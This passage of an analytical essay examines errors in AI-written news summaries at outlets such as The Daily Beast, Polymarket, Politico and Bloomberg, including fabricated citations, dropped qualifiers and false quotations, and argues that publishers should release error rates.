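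The Daily Beast, a political tabloid, tried AI for its "cheats", which are news summaries of about 150 words. *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* (Arana, 2026) describes an experiment with guardrails in which an error still got through, so the case mainly shows that guardrails can fail. How serious the failure is depends on the error rate. One error in ten summaries would be a serious problem, while one in 10,000 would be a better record than most human writers have.

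### Polymarket's timelines, from the open web

Polymarket, a website where people bet on current events, shows AI-written news timelines beside its markets. The timelines are based on search results from Linkup, which sells web search for AI applications, so no editor has vetted the sources. Columbia Journalism Review's *Polymarket’s AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (2026) reports the Tow Center's analysis of 152 markets, each with at least $1 million at stake. Their timelines had more than 65,000 entries.

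Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had not announced a run for president in 2028, but one entry reported that she was running and cited the Associated Press, with a link to a page that did not exist. Although Pennsylvania's election for governor was not until November 2026, other entries reported that Governor Josh Shapiro lost his bid for re-election in July 2025 and won it that September.

The Associated Press confirmed that 353 of the web addresses cited as its stories were not authentic, or about one for every 184 entries. This counts only one kind of error involving one news agency, so the share of entries with errors must be higher.

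The timelines also contained source errors. In May 2026, an entry credited the *Financial Times* with reporting that the United States and Iran had reached a deal, but the newspaper had reported that they were "edging closer" to one. The entry linked to a site in the pro-Russian Pravda network, which had changed the report to say that a deal had been reached. The timelines cited this network more than a thousand times, and dozens of those links carried the name of a reputable outlet.

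A closed archive would have kept out the Pravda site, and a simple check of each link would have caught the missing Associated Press pages. Neither would necessarily have stopped a model from inventing a candidacy, as Politico's tool shows. It isn't clear whether Linkup's software or Polymarket's wrote the entries, and Polymarket did not answer the Tow Center's questions. Polymarket labels the feature experimental, and its terms require users to agree that they aren't relying on any information on the site.

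### Features that the cases share

All these systems shortened their sources, and they often cut the words that limited a claim. Dropping "warrant for" turns a warrant for Netanyahu's arrest into an arrest, and dropping "edging closer to" turns talks into a deal. The Pravda site made the second change before Polymarket's software repeated it, so people also shorten stories this way. A one-line summary has little room for a qualification, and no surrounding text to help the reader guess that one is missing.

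Several of the systems also had to combine stories. Apple's model merged a stack of alerts, and Politico advertised that Report Builder would blend relevant material into "a single unified, powerful narrative". A system that combines stories can attach a name from one to an event in another, or make an old article sound current. The Post's software seems to have avoided some of this risk by writing each story's script separately and joining them afterwards, but it still produced false quotations.

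False premises are less obvious in Polymarket's timelines, where each entry explains why a price moved. The price movements are real, but prices can move without any news, and a system that must always give a reason may make one up. The request for a report on the basket weavers was also based on the premise that there was something to report. Neither format had an obvious place to say that nothing had happened.

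A conversational format also creates pressure to depart from the source. Two hosts who only read out facts would be dull, so a lively script has them react to the news, and their reactions can easily include comments the reporter never made. Spoken paraphrase also turns easily into quotation, and the same can happen in print. *AI journalism mistakes* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the *New York Times* published an AI-generated summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader, as a quotation from him.

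A plainer format would not necessarily be safe. Bloomberg's bullet points summarised one article at a time in a neutral style, and the company still had to correct dozens of them. Nobody has published a comparison in which the same model summarises the same articles in different formats.

### Missing denominators

Cases become public because something went wrong, and reporters are more likely to cover an amusing or embarrassing error than a slightly wrong date. Report Builder may have written many useful reports, as Politico's statement about its subscribers implies, but the company didn't say how many reports there were or how many errors they contained. The Post's percentages also come without the number of scripts tested, so readers can't tell how much of the difference between 68% and 84% was due to chance.

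The people who supplied the evidence also had interests in the outcome. Politico's union was enforcing a contract, and the Post's journalists were watching software do work their colleagues had done. Publishers have reason to call a failing product a test. These interests cast less doubt on errors that anyone can check, such as the one involving the basket weavers, than on general claims that a tool was full of mistakes or that its users loved it.

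Publishers could supply the missing figures. IRE's *Inside The New York Times's A.I. Toolkit* (2025) describes how the newspaper developed a way to measure the quality of summaries from Echo, a tool that summarises many articles at once. The newspaper's developers had recognised that a prompt that works on five articles may fail on the next 50, and that skimming the output is not a reliable check. Bloomberg's journalists generate similar data when they remove bad summaries. The number removed for factual errors, alongside the number published, would show far more about the reliability of Bloomberg's summaries than the three dozen corrections do.
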